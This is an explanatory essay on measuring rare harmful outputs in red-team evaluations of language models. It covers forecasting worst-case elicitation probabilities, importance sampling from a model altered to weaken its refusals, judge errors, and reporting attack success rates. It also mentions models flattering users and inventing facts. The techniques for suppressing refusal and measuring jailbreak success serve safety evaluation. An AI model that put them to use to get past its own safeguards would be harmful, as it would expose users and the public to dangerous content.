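For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor at every further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%.

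In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with one particular harmful sentence, then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In a separate comparison that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

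A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was larger still, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they erred on the cautious side more often than SABER did.

The method still depends heavily on a few extreme results. Suppose the ten scores in the example would lie exactly on the line, except that the highest probability among 1,000 prompts is measured as 10⁻³ instead of the correct 10⁻⁴. Refitting the line would raise the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to between 10% and 15%, depending on which variable the regression predicts. The highest of the ten points has the most influence on the slope, and extending the line magnifies its error. Jones and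 colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and the possibility that a test set is too small to show the true shape of the tail.

The main test needed no judge because the researchers computed the probability of a fixed sentence from the model's own output probabilities. This avoids false positives but misses every other wording of the same harmful answer. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 responses per prompt and counted a response as harmful if it contained a chosen keyword. This method can produce false positives because a harmless response can contain the keyword too. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

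### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities by repetition takes many samples. Angell and colleagues needed fewer because they used importance sampling, the rare-event method behind their paraphrase estimates. They altered the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, which gave them a temporary, less safe version. This version often produces harmful responses, so a small sample contains many of them. The researchers then corrected their estimates to account for sampling from the altered model instead of the original.

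The correction gives each harmful response a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For *k* sampled responses *xᵢ*, with *Jᵢ* equal to 1 if the judge considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of harm is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,J_i$$

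Suppose 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/1,000, so the weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated harmful-response rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Finding 50 harmful responses by sampling from the original model would have taken about 500,000 trials.

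If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few responses get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' probabilities, or switched to the original model after the first part of a response. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, the importance-sampling estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to leading questions. Importance sampling did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviors.

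The agreement is limited evidence. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1% with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the benchmark was itself imprecise for rare harms. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion.

Judge errors can distort this estimate more than they would an ordinary average. The original model refuses more often than the unsafe one, so refusals have an average weight slightly above 1. In the example above, the 50 real harmful responses have a combined weight of 0.05. If the judge misread one typical refusal as harmful, it would add about 1.1 to that total and raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 23 in 10,000. A team using this method should therefore check the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

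Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals, which outside red teams seldom have for commercial models. The estimate applies only to the exact prompts tested, not to paraphrases.

To predict the risk from new prompts, Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their estimates for 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the highest probability among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but a random split almost certainly put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, so the new prompts resembled the old ones more closely than an attacker's prompts might. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. SABER's α and β describe one set of goals and one attack, and would need fitting again for others.

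### What to report with a maximum

None of these methods can distinguish a false positive from a real success, so a team still has to review the flagged responses. The team has no reason to discard the maximum if it publishes enough information for readers to judge how much depends on one trial.

Suppose a red team tests a model on 50 goals, with one prompt per goal, and runs each prompt 200 times. A judge scores the severity of each response from 0 to 10 and flags any score of 7 or higher. The highest score the judge gives is 10.

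| Information | Result in this example |
|---|---|
| Trials | 200 at each of 50 goals, 10,000 in total |
| Judged successes | 10, at four goals (6, 2, 1 and 1) |
| Two highest scores | 10 and 8 |
| Judge precision, from reading all flagged responses | 8 of 10 real, or 80% |
| Real successes | 8, at three goals (5, 2 and 1) |
| Fresh trials of the prompt that scored 10 | 2 more responses of severity 10 in 1,000 |

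The response that scored 10 was real, and it was the only success at its goal. If it had been false, the maximum would have fallen to 8, which is still a serious result. If the next-highest score had been 1, almost the whole finding would have depended on that one response.

Reading the flagged responses revealed two false positives, including the only judged success at one goal. Removing them lowered ASR@200 from 8% to 6% and ASR@10, calculated with the formula for *n* trials, from 0.93% to 0.75%. The trial-level success rate was 0.08%. All three rates describe the same campaign, so a reader can choose the one that fits how many tries an attacker is likely to have.

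The first 200 trials of the most dangerous prompt give an estimated rate of 0.5%, but the team picked that prompt because of its result. The fresh trials give a fairer estimate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.7%. They also show that the response was repeatable, which the original campaign could not show.

The precision figure covers only the responses that the judge flagged. If people read a random sample of 300 unflagged responses and found nothing harmful, up to about 1% of all unflagged responses could still be harmful. That would be about 100 responses, far more than the eight real successes. The team should also publish how many unflagged responses people read, because the number of successes could be much too low even though people read every flagged response.

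A short summary of the campaign could then read: "The worst response scored 10 out of 10. It was one of eight confirmed successes in 10,000 trials, the next-highest score was 8, and the same prompt produced two more 10s in 1,000 new trials."
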